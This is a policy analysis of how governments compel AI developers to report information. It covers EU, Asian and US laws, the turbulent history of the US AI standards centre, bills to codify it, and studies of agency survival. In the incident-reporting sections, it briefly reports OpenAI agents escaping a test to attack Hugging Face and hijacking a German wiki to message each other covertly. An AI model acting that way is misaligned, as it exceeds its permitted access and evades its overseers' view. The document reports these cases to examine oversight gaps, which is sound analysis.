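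The penalties are much weaker than the powers. The act provides for fines of up to 30 million won (less than €20,000) for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, or ignoring a corrective order, but not for refusing to hand over documents. If a company refused, the ministry would have to find a breach without the documents, order the company to correct it and wait for the company to disobey before it could impose a fine. A large Korean company would probably cooperate anyway because it has other business with the ministry, but a foreign developer has less reason to.

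Under Article 16 of Japan's AI Promotion Act, the government studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and gives companies guidance and advice based on what it finds. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the Act contains no penalties, so they cannot be fined for failing to do so.

This approach had an early test in January 2026, when users of X were getting its chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of real people. The Japanese government asked X to fix the problem and warned that it would consider other legal measures. X restricted the feature, but regulators in Europe and elsewhere, some of which could fine it, were pressing X at the same time, so the episode is weak evidence of how well Japan's request would have worked alone.

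### California and New York

Two American states require developers to report certain information without being asked. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The office otherwise deals mostly with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

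SB 53 does not let the emergency office demand further documents or test a model. If a summary is vague, the office can ask for more, but only the attorney general, who has general powers of investigation, could force the company to answer. The law depends heavily on developers recognising and admitting their own problems, although it also protects employees who report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A financial regulator is used to examining unwilling companies, so it may be better suited to handling these reports than an emergency service.

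### An executive order with borrowed powers

The US federal government compelled developers to report before either state did, although Congress had passed no AI law requiring it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute best known for letting the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones. Section 705 of the act also lets the president demand information from companies to administer it. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

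The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from two groups of companies. Those that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations had to describe their plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. This threshold was about five times the estimated amount used to train GPT-4. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, it was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

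The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel AI developers to report to the government. That September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, and it expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies.

Critics, including Republican officials and industry groups, doubted that the statute authorised the order. It lets the president gather information for purposes connected with national defence, and they saw the order as peacetime regulation of a commercial product. The Supreme Court had also become suspicious of agencies that claim major new powers under old statutes. Defenders could point out that the Commerce Department had used section 705 for decades to survey defence suppliers, and that the statute's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. No court decided the question,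 but the defenders probably had the better case for a survey of a few companies and a weaker one for a permanent system of AI oversight.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, and the proposed rule never became final. The reporting duty rested only on the executive order, although a statute backed its penalties. The revocation did not change section 705, so a later president could try to impose a similar duty under it if Congress keeps renewing the act.

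### Italy against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Since 2018, Article 58 of the GDPR has let data protection authorities demand any information they need from a company, audit it and enter its premises. They can also restrict or ban the use of personal data. A company that defies them risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Italy's authority, the Garante, was the first to use these powers against a leading chatbot. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and to report within 20 days how it had addressed the authority's concerns. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order, which included a clear notice about the use of personal data in training, a way for people to object, and age checks. OpenAI met enough of them to bring ChatGPT back on 28 April.

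In December 2024, 21 months after the investigation began, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without a proper legal basis. The provisional order, by contrast, had led OpenAI to change the product within a month. OpenAI appealed the fine, calling it nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

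On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek which personal data they collected, where the data came from and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient and ordered them on 30 January to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but many people could still reach the chatbot through its website.

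DeepSeek did eventually negotiate with another Italian body, the competition authority, which also enforces consumer law. The regulator had objected that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough about false answers, and it closed the case in January 2026 in return for binding commitments. A company that rejects one regulator's authority may therefore still deal with another when it wants to keep its users.

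The table shows what each law could cost Tarn, the invented company with a turnover of €20 billion.

| Law | Who receives the information | When | Highest fine for Tarn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office | On request | €600 million |
| GDPR | Data protection authorities | On request, if personal data is involved | €800 million |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Science ministry | After a complaint or suspicion | 30 million won, for ignoring a corrective order |
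| Japan's AI Promotion Act | National government | When it asks for cooperation | None |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | After incidents, and about every three months | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Office in the financial regulator | After incidents, from 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Defense Production Act | Commerce Department | Under the 2023 order, until January 2025 | $10,000, with prison possible for individuals |

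Tarn earns the South Korean maximum about every half minute.

### Companies abroad and their secrets

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out. Most developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there whom the Commission can contact. Collecting a fine is harder if the company has no assets in Europe. In 2022 the Garante fined Clearview AI, an American face recognition company, €20 million. Clearview has no office in the EU, denies that European law applies to it and has reportedly not paid.

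OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have too much European business to behave like Clearview, but a developer that publishes its weights and sells nothing might. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office could not keep a model out of the European market, and that even if it could, people might still get it online. Article 93 contradicts his first claim. His second is right, at least for models anyone can download, because a recall cannot remove copies from people's own computers.

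Under EU rules, a company must hand over documents even if they contain business secrets, but it can mark those secrets to limit who else may see them. If the Commission's case against Tarn relied on a rival's confidential files, Tarn's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read them but could not show them to Tarn. California lets developers black out trade secrets in the safety documents they publish if they explain why and keep the full version for five years.

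A company accused of an offence has some right to silence. In a 1989 competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and existing documents but may not force a company to admit an infringement. The same limit probably applies under the AI Act. The AI Office could require Tarn to hand over its test logs, but not to state that it had tested too little.

### Models that are not yet on the market

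The AI Act's exemption for pre-release testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Experts disagree about whether it covers a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test, as OpenAI's did before attacking Hugging Face. The German think tank cep argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the duty to report incidents applies only to models already on the market, and that this model was unreleased. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the duty does apply to this incident but warns that the act may not cover future ones.

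The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. The act's preamble gives this reading some support, because its exception for purely internal use depends partly on people's rights being unaffected. But Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, does not think a case-by-case approach gives companies enough legal certainty. If the courts read the exception broadly, the AI Office would have its strongest powers only after a dangerous model had gone on sale.

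The office gets some information before then, because a developer has to inform the Commission once it knows that a model it is working on will rank among the most advanced. Some much weaker laws cover more of what happens inside companies. Biden's order covered planned training runs, and California's summaries cover models that a company uses only internally. Data protection authorities can also act early, since training a model on personal data already counts as processing that data.

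### Which incidents must companies report?

Under the AI Act, a developer whose model poses a systemic risk must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay". The act's definition includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If an AI agent breaks into a website, looks around and leaves, that may not count as a serious incident. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

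OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows how much discretion this leaves developers. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company was in contact with the AI Office about an incident known as "RubyGems" but had not filed a formal report. It did file one about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over to send each other messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the agents did this in the spring and that the Commission would not disclose when the report arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was late.

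Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes one way around this, a secure channel through which developers' employees can report violations to the AI Office. A tip from an engineer could alert the office to a document it would not otherwise know to request.

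### Who reads the answers?

A power to demand information is of limited use to a body that cannot check what it receives. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports a parliamentary reply in which Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit. That unit has to follow every leading developer in the world, and the August requests alone went to more than 30 companies.

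An expert can read a safety report in a few days, but verifying it can take weeks. Suppose Tarn reports that its model gives no useful help to people trying to build a biological weapon. To test this claim, the office would need biologists, engineers who can get around the model's safeguards, and enough computing power to run thousands of attempts. Uuk describes an open letter that asks EU leaders to build this capacity because the act's most demanding duties depend largely on what developers report about themselves.

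The Commission can hire outside experts, but Christoph warns that the pool of people qualified to evaluate the most advanced models is even smaller than the office's own staff. Many of them work for developers or recently did, and the Commission must consider any contracts they had with developers in the 12 months before an evaluation. This may be one reason the Commission has so far sent only questions, which lawyers and policy officers can write.

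## What happened to the US institute, which has no statute of its own?

The American AI safety institute cannot require anything of developers, and no act of Congress requires it to exist. Since 2023 it has worked under two presidents with opposite views of AI safety and has had three names. Its history is therefore a good test of what an administration can do to an oversight body without anyone else's consent.

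### From safety institute to standards centre

The Commerce Department established the institute at President Biden's direction, a few days after his executive order of October 2023. The order gave NIST a long list of guidelines to write but did not establish an institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release. By the end of that year it had published the results of tests of one model from each company, run jointly with the British institute.

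President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended developers' duty to report. The institute stayed open because its legal basis was a departmental decision and NIST's statutory powers. Three days later Trump ordered agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February.

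Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute's standards had always been voluntary, so companies could already ignore them.

The institute's mission changed more than its name. Under Biden, it set out to advance the science of AI safety. The centre is now in its third incarnation, and its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists six tasks that have hardly changed since June 2025. The centre is industry's "primary point of contact" in government. It leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, compares American systems with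 those of adversaries, and looks for backdoors in foreign ones. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

Much of the technical work carried over, since the institute had already tested for hacking and biological risks under Biden. But the centre that examines American companies' models now also has to defend those companies against foreign regulators. Lutnick could add that task without a vote, hearing or public consultation.

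### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, and dropped Burns within days. Accounts of the reason differ. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic. A Commerce Department official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction, and Mitchell's sources said the decision came midway through Burns's onboarding. A correction to Mitchell's article withdrew an earlier statement that Burns would leave the centre, perhaps because the department did not consider that Burns had ever joined.

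The Post's explanation is plausible, since the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused it unrestricted use of its models, and the Commerce Department offered no other reason. It is a little odd that the White House noticed a well-known researcher's last employer so late. But the department had no legal duty to explain the decision to Congress or anyone else, so the public record may never become clearer. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took the job instead.

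By early June the centre had announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), these cover testing before and after release and research on AI capabilities and security. The centre had also renegotiated its Biden-era agreements with developers to fit Lutnick's directives.

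### The order of 2 June and the publication halt

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. Agencies are to use the time to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

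The order gave the main tasks to other agencies. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

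Gizmodo, citing a Wall Street Journal story, reports that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. There are good reasons to involve the NSA, which knows what attackers can do and can handle secrets that a standards agency normally can't. But the NSA also exploits software weaknesses to spy, so it has motives for secrecy that NIST doesn't share. The episode also shows how an administration can sideline a testing body without closing it, by sending the most important work elsewhere.

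The Journal also reported on 9 June that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had instructed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. The centre could continue testing and share its findings with other agencies. Cairncross's office, which in September asked developers to hold new models back from British testers, is part of the White House and has no formal authority over NIST. But the centre had no legal grounds to refuse an instruction that the commerce secretary was willing to accept.

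The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and later evidence supports its report only in part. In November an Associated Press investigation, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. The finding that it had stopped publishing is too sweeping, because NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. The centre has also published guidance since then.

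A single assessment is not enough to tell whether the halt covered mainly American models or someone made an exception for a Chinese one. Either way, the administration could choose which findings the public would see. If an American government body publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models but withholds those of American ones, foreign readers will discount its reports even when they are accurate.

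Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the halt in the letter, which he sent to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He did not object to the NSA's role but wanted the agency to work alongside CAISI. Much of his argument was about competition. He argued that the centre's published findings on security holes in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products, and that open results help outside researchers build better tests. He asked the White House to allow the research to be published "to the extent possible". Budd could not cite a law that the halt had broken, because no law required the centre to publish its evaluations.

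Fall did not stay long either. On 21 July, Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Fall had resigned after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would be acting head.

### The centre since July

Raman was still the centre's acting head in November. The Senate has confirmed Raman to the NIST post, a step the centre's own directors don't need, but Raman also has to run the rest of NIST. The federal law that limits how long acting officials may serve covers only posts that require Senate confirmation, so the administration can leave the centre without a permanent director indefinitely.

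The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August. As of 10 September, it had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not tell what developers had agreed to or what role, if any, CAISI played.

The centre's second change of name had little to do with its work. Trump issued his order on the term "super intelligence" in September, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), and by October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On its web page, "SI" has replaced "AI". Terrill (2026) notes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate.

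Two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices, a less visible change that may matter more. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Critics told the AP they feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others expected the centre, whose budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, to gain prominence and perhaps money.

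The British institute's move to the Cabinet Office raises the same hopes and fears, but the government announced it in a public document, and MPs can question the minister responsible. An informal reporting line in Washington gives Congress little to examine, because the centre still formally reports to NIST and the Commerce Department.

### What survived

The centre kept its place in NIST, its agreements with developers and at least part of its staff, though the Associated Press mentions that some staff left. It also continued its technical work. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents might act outside their instructions during training or testing. The practices include keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, checking containment before restarting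 an agent, and notifying the government. Budd had asked for this sort of cooperation with the NSA.

In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a consultation on how to measure the extra ability people gain from using AI. The public can comment until 22 February 2027. NIST also lists a joint exercise with the British institute, a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined, and a memorandum under which the centre helps evaluate AI that federal agencies are considering buying.

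None of this had legal protection. The testing survived because both administrations wanted it, Biden's for safety and Trump's mainly for national security and competition with China. The developers wanted it too, and OpenAI had called for a stronger centre a week before the publication halt. But the centre's mission, leadership and freedom to publish all changed with the administration's preferences. An administration that saw no use for the testing could have ended it too.

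### Three bills

Members of Congress have proposed three ways to write the centre into law. In February 2026 Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. The 2024 version would have codified the AI Safety Institute. According to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), the new version reflects the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the centre.

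The other two proposals come from the House. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, deals only with the centre. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) is much broader, combining a statute for the centre with duties for developers, worker training and limits on state AI laws. The draft is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed the order that gave the cyber tests to other agencies.

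| | Future of AI Innovation Act | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the director | Not in the sponsors' summary | Commerce secretary, through an under secretary | Commerce secretary |
| Who can dismiss the director | Not in the sponsors' summary | Commerce secretary; no stated causes needed | Commerce secretary; no stated causes needed |
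| Funding | Not in the sponsors' summary | $20m a year authorised for 2027–2032 | $100m a year authorised for 2027–2029, plus fees |
| Publication | Voluntary guidelines and standards | Must publish its standards, may publish evaluations | Must publish summaries of audit findings |
| Power to compel | Voluntary standards only, in the summary | None | Developers must report incidents; no right to test models |
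| Expiry of the centre's statute | Not in the sponsors' summary | After five years | After three years |
| Last known step | Reintroduced in the Senate, 26 February 2026 | House committee approval, 25 June 2026 | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

Neither House text covers dismissal of the director. Under a long-standing rule of American law, whoever appoints an official can also dismiss them unless a statute provides otherwise, so the commerce secretary could dismiss the director at will. The AI Security and Innovation Act does require the secretary to choose someone with suitable experience.

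Congress might be able to protect the institute's director from removal by the president despite *Trump v. Slaughter*. That case concerned commissioners who exercise executive power, whereas a director who only tests models and writes voluntary guidance issues no binding rules and takes nobody to court. Congress can probably offer less protection as it gives the director more authority, so protection would be harder to justify under the Great American AI Act, whose director would license and discipline private auditors and set fees by regulation.

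Congress would still have to appropriate the authorised sums, but under the draft the centre could spend the fees it collects without waiting for an appropriation. It could charge large developers and the auditors it licenses, but only enough to recover its costs. The fees would shield part of the budget from both Congress and the White House. Developers could not easily bargain over individual payments, because the director would have to set the fees through a formal rule with public comment.

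The two House texts also differ on hiring. Both let the centre pay technical experts up to the vice president's salary, but the AI Security and Innovation Act caps the number of these experts at 15. At the committee meeting in June, Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap and then withdrew it, Roll Call reports.

The AI Security and Innovation Act lets the director publish an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", but it bars the centre from releasing information that a developer has supplied without the developer's consent. A developer could therefore block the release of its own documents, though perhaps not of results the centre obtained itself. Evaluations of openly downloadable Chinese models would be the easiest to publish, because the centre can test those models without anyone's help.

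The Great American AI Act draft has the same consent rule and no duty to publish evaluations of particular models, but it would make developers publish more. Before or when releasing a new frontier model, a developer would have to post its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. It could redact trade secrets and security matters if it explained why.

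The AI Security and Innovation Act expressly denies the director any regulatory or enforcement authority. It also bars governments at every level from regulating a company using information that the company has given the centre. The centre's testing agreements would remain voluntary.

The draft sets the same deadlines as California for reporting critical safety incidents, such as stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and the same maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Under the draft, each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that reported a month late could owe about $30 million. The centre could not impose this penalty itself; the US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports, would have to seek it in court.

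The draft would also have the centre supervise private auditors, who would check developers' compliance and judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The centre would receive the results and could refer problems to the attorney general. This is hard to reconcile with another clause, which bars governments from using information that companies share with the centre to regulate them. A developer in trouble over an audit would probably invoke that clause, so Congress would be wise to clarify it rather than leave its meaning to the courts.

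Both House texts would end the centre's statute after a few years unless Congress renewed it. The Commerce Department could then presumably run the centre under NIST's general powers again, but an opponent could cite the expiry as a reason to close it. In the Great American AI Act, the three-year limit applies to the section on the centre, and developers' reporting duties are in a separate section. If those duties continued after the limit, developers might have to send their reports to a director whose post no longer existed.

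None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, and none is known to have got further than the committee vote in June. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, supported more money for the centre but told members to avoid undermining "future progress on the bill". The Great American AI Act will be harder to pass because it would also override many state AI laws. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

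Supporters could still attach a bill to a larger one. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which both House texts would amend, became law this way, as part of the annual defence act, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto.

### What would the bills have changed in 2026?

If Congress had passed one of the House texts before 2026, the centre would have had a statutory basis, and the Commerce Department could not have closed it without a new act. Nobody tried to close it in 2026, so this protection would not have been tested.

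A statute would have made the autumn renaming harder by fixing the centre's name. Even so, this is a weak safeguard, because Congress named the Department of Defense, and in September 2025 Trump issued an executive order authorising the department to use the name Department of War.

Burns would have had no more protection than before. The secretary could have withdrawn the appointment for any reason, and a qualification requirement would hardly have helped, since Fall was qualified too. Congress could have required the secretary to send it a written explanation for dismissing a director, which would at least have produced an official account to compare with the Post's. But such rules work only if the administration follows them. Federal law requires presidents to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, a watchdog inside a federal agency. In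 January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without meeting these requirements. A judge found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors general.

A statute could not have prevented Fall from resigning, and under either House text Raman could have stayed on as acting head. Both texts give the secretary three months to appoint a director, but that period starts when the act passes or the centre is established, so it covers the first appointment and does not expressly apply to later vacancies.

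The bills would have made a modest difference to the June order. Both House texts entitle the director to take part in any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies, and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The centre could therefore have taken part when officials designed the cyber tests. It would also have had a statutory duty to evaluate American systems, which an executive order cannot cancel. But Trump could still have given the classified tests to the NSA. The right to send advice to the White House would have made it harder to object to the informal reporting line, although an act could distinguish between offering the president findings and letting his staff edit them.

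The publication halt is the event that different wording could most easily have prevented. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the director would have decided whether to publish. Cairncross would have had to persuade Fall or get the secretary to overrule or replace Fall. That would have taken more effort than sending an instruction, but it would not have been much of an obstacle. The Great American AI Act would have let the public read developers' own risk assessments during the halt, but without an independent check from the centre.

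A firmer clause could require the centre to publish each evaluation within, say, 60 days of finishing it, with only classified or commercially sensitive details removed. American courts can order an agency to take a specific step by a statutory deadline, but they are much less willing to tell an official how to use their discretion. If the clause had said "shall" instead of "may", Budd could have accused the White House of breaking the law. The administration could still have classified most of a report, but it would have had to do this separately for each evaluation.

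## Do bodies created by statute last longer?

The sponsors of the three American bills assume that a centre with its own statute would be harder to close. The political scientist David Lewis tested this assumption on several hundred US agencies, and his results mostly support it.

### How often American agencies end

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) identified 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, using the US Government Manual, an official directory with an appendix of agencies that no longer exist. This source allowed Lewis to count short-lived agencies that earlier work had missed. Political scientists had long thought of government agencies as close to immortal, and a well-known 1976 study by Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 had closed in half a century. But Kaufman looked only at agencies that existed in 1923 and in 1973, so he missed any that were founded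 and closed between those years.

By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended, which is 59%, although the article gives 62%. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, its place in government and its functions had all changed. A new name alone was not enough, so by this rule the renamed American AI institute has not ended.

To find out what made closure more likely, Lewis used a Cox model, a standard tool in medical research on survival. The risk that an agency closes in a given year, if it has lasted that long, is

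h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the basic risk at age t. Each x is a circumstance, such as whether a statute created the agency (1 for yes, 0 for no), and each β is how much that circumstance raises or lowers the risk. A β of −0.73, for instance, multiplies the risk by exp(−0.73), or 0.48. The table gives the main results of Lewis's first model, with ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

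| Circumstance | β | Risk multiplied by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute created the agency | −0.73 | 0.48 | 0.37–0.63 |
| President from a different party than the founding president | 0.52 | 1.68 | 1.21–2.35 |
| Same party holds the presidency and Congress | 0.67 | 1.95 | 1.43–2.67 |
| War | 0.96 | 2.61 | 1.91–3.57 |
| Founders meant the agency to be temporary | 1.30 | 3.67 | 1.92–7.01 |

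In a given year, a statutory agency was about half as likely to close as one based on executive action. On average, just under 4% of agencies closed each year. If the yearly risk of closure is 5% without a statute and 2.5% with one, 60% of bodies without a statute will survive ten years, compared with 78% of those with one.

The effects multiply, so a statutory agency under a president from the other party has 0.81 times the risk (0.48 × 1.68) of a non-statutory agency under a friendly president. In this model, the statute slightly more than offsets the change of party. If the new president's party also controls Congress, the figure rises to about 1.6, because the statute's opponents then have the votes to repeal it.

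The 2002 article left open whether insulation from the president also helps agencies last. Lewis found in a 2004 article that agencies designed to be insulated, for example by placing them outside the departments or giving their leaders fixed terms, did last longer. Those agencies date from a time when courts still enforced removal protections, so the finding may not hold for new ones.

Lewis also left out purely advisory bodies and research institutions, so most AI councils and several AI safety institutes would not have been in the data.

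### Does the statute do the protecting?

A bill needs a majority in both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature, so a body created by statute already has powerful supporters, who might have kept it open even without the statute. Lewis's models control for whether the agency was temporary and whether it had its own line in the budget. Statutory agencies had an even larger advantage in a smaller sample with actual budget figures (β = −0.93), so size doesn't explain it. But no variable measures how much support an agency had when it began.

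The bias could also run the other way. A party that expects to lose the next election has the most reason to write its favourite agency into law, and such an agency has determined enemies from the start. On balance, a statute probably cuts the risk of abolition by less than half. Some effect is likely, though, because opponents of a statutory body, unlike those of other bodies, have to pass a bill to abolish it.

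Late codification can also distort the comparison, because bodies that had already lasted for years before getting a statute would look durable even if the statute had no effect. If Congress writes CAISI into law in 2027, for example, the centre will by then have survived for more than three years and a change of president.

Lewis found American agencies most at risk when the executive also controlled the legislature, as it normally does in a parliamentary system. A British statute should therefore protect a body less than an American statute does. The government mainly needs parliamentary time to repeal it, although that was enough to keep the Hearing Aid Council going for five years after its own leaders wanted it closed.

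*The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky, Moseley and colleagues, 2016) examines the survival of British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention, while missed performance targets did not make closure more likely. Executive agencies have no statutes of their own, so the study cannot show whether a statute would have saved them. Its findings do suggest that an AI institute might need protection, because it is often in the news and each new minister inherits it from a predecessor.

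### A board without enough members

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. Congress made it an independent agency in 2007. At most three of its five members can belong to the same party, and it needs three members for a quorum.

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, the White House personnel office told the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to resign within two days or lose their posts. Trump then dismissed all three. One seat was already vacant, so a single Republican remained. Congress had not abolished the board, which kept its statute and staff, but it could no longer adopt reports or start new investigations as a board.

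Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. They alleged that the only purpose of the dismissals was to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Their case was difficult because the statute gives members six-year terms but contains no removal protection, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports. On 21 May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton inferred this protection from the board's design as a nonpartisan body of experts. Without it, he reasoned, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

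Less than six weeks later, on 1 July, the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended the ruling. It thought the government would probably win, because the president can dismiss senior officials at will unless a statute clearly provides otherwise. The court later put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*.

The case was still open in November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to side with the dismissed members. Four days later, a panel of the same court considered removals at two little-known boards, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026). Winning would now help only one of the two plaintiffs. Felten's term expired in January 2025, and the right to stay on until a successor arrived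 ran out a year later. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but one member is not enough for a quorum.

Congress can use a quorum rule to stop a president's appointees from acting alone. But the privacy board shows that a president can use the same rule to disable a body by removing members and not replacing them. In July 2026 Trump went further and removed every member of the Election Assistance Commission. *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?* (Blacksberg, 2026) explains the consequences. The commission resembles an AI institute more than most regulators do, since it tests voting machines and writes voluntary standards for them. Career staff can continue daily work, but decisions on technology and standards may suffer, according to *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Federal law requires three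 commissioners to approve any official action. The commission had too few from the end of 2010 until early 2015, so it could not update its guidelines for voting machines during that time.

### The Latombe case

The privacy board also has a role in a data-transfer arrangement with the European Union. In July 2023 the European Commission decided that the United States protected Europeans' personal data well enough for companies to send it there freely. The decision relied on new American safeguards against surveillance, including a Data Protection Review Court, which hears Europeans' complaints. The US attorney general created this court by regulation, under an executive order. The attorney general consults the privacy board when choosing the judges, and the order invites the board to review the complaints system each year.

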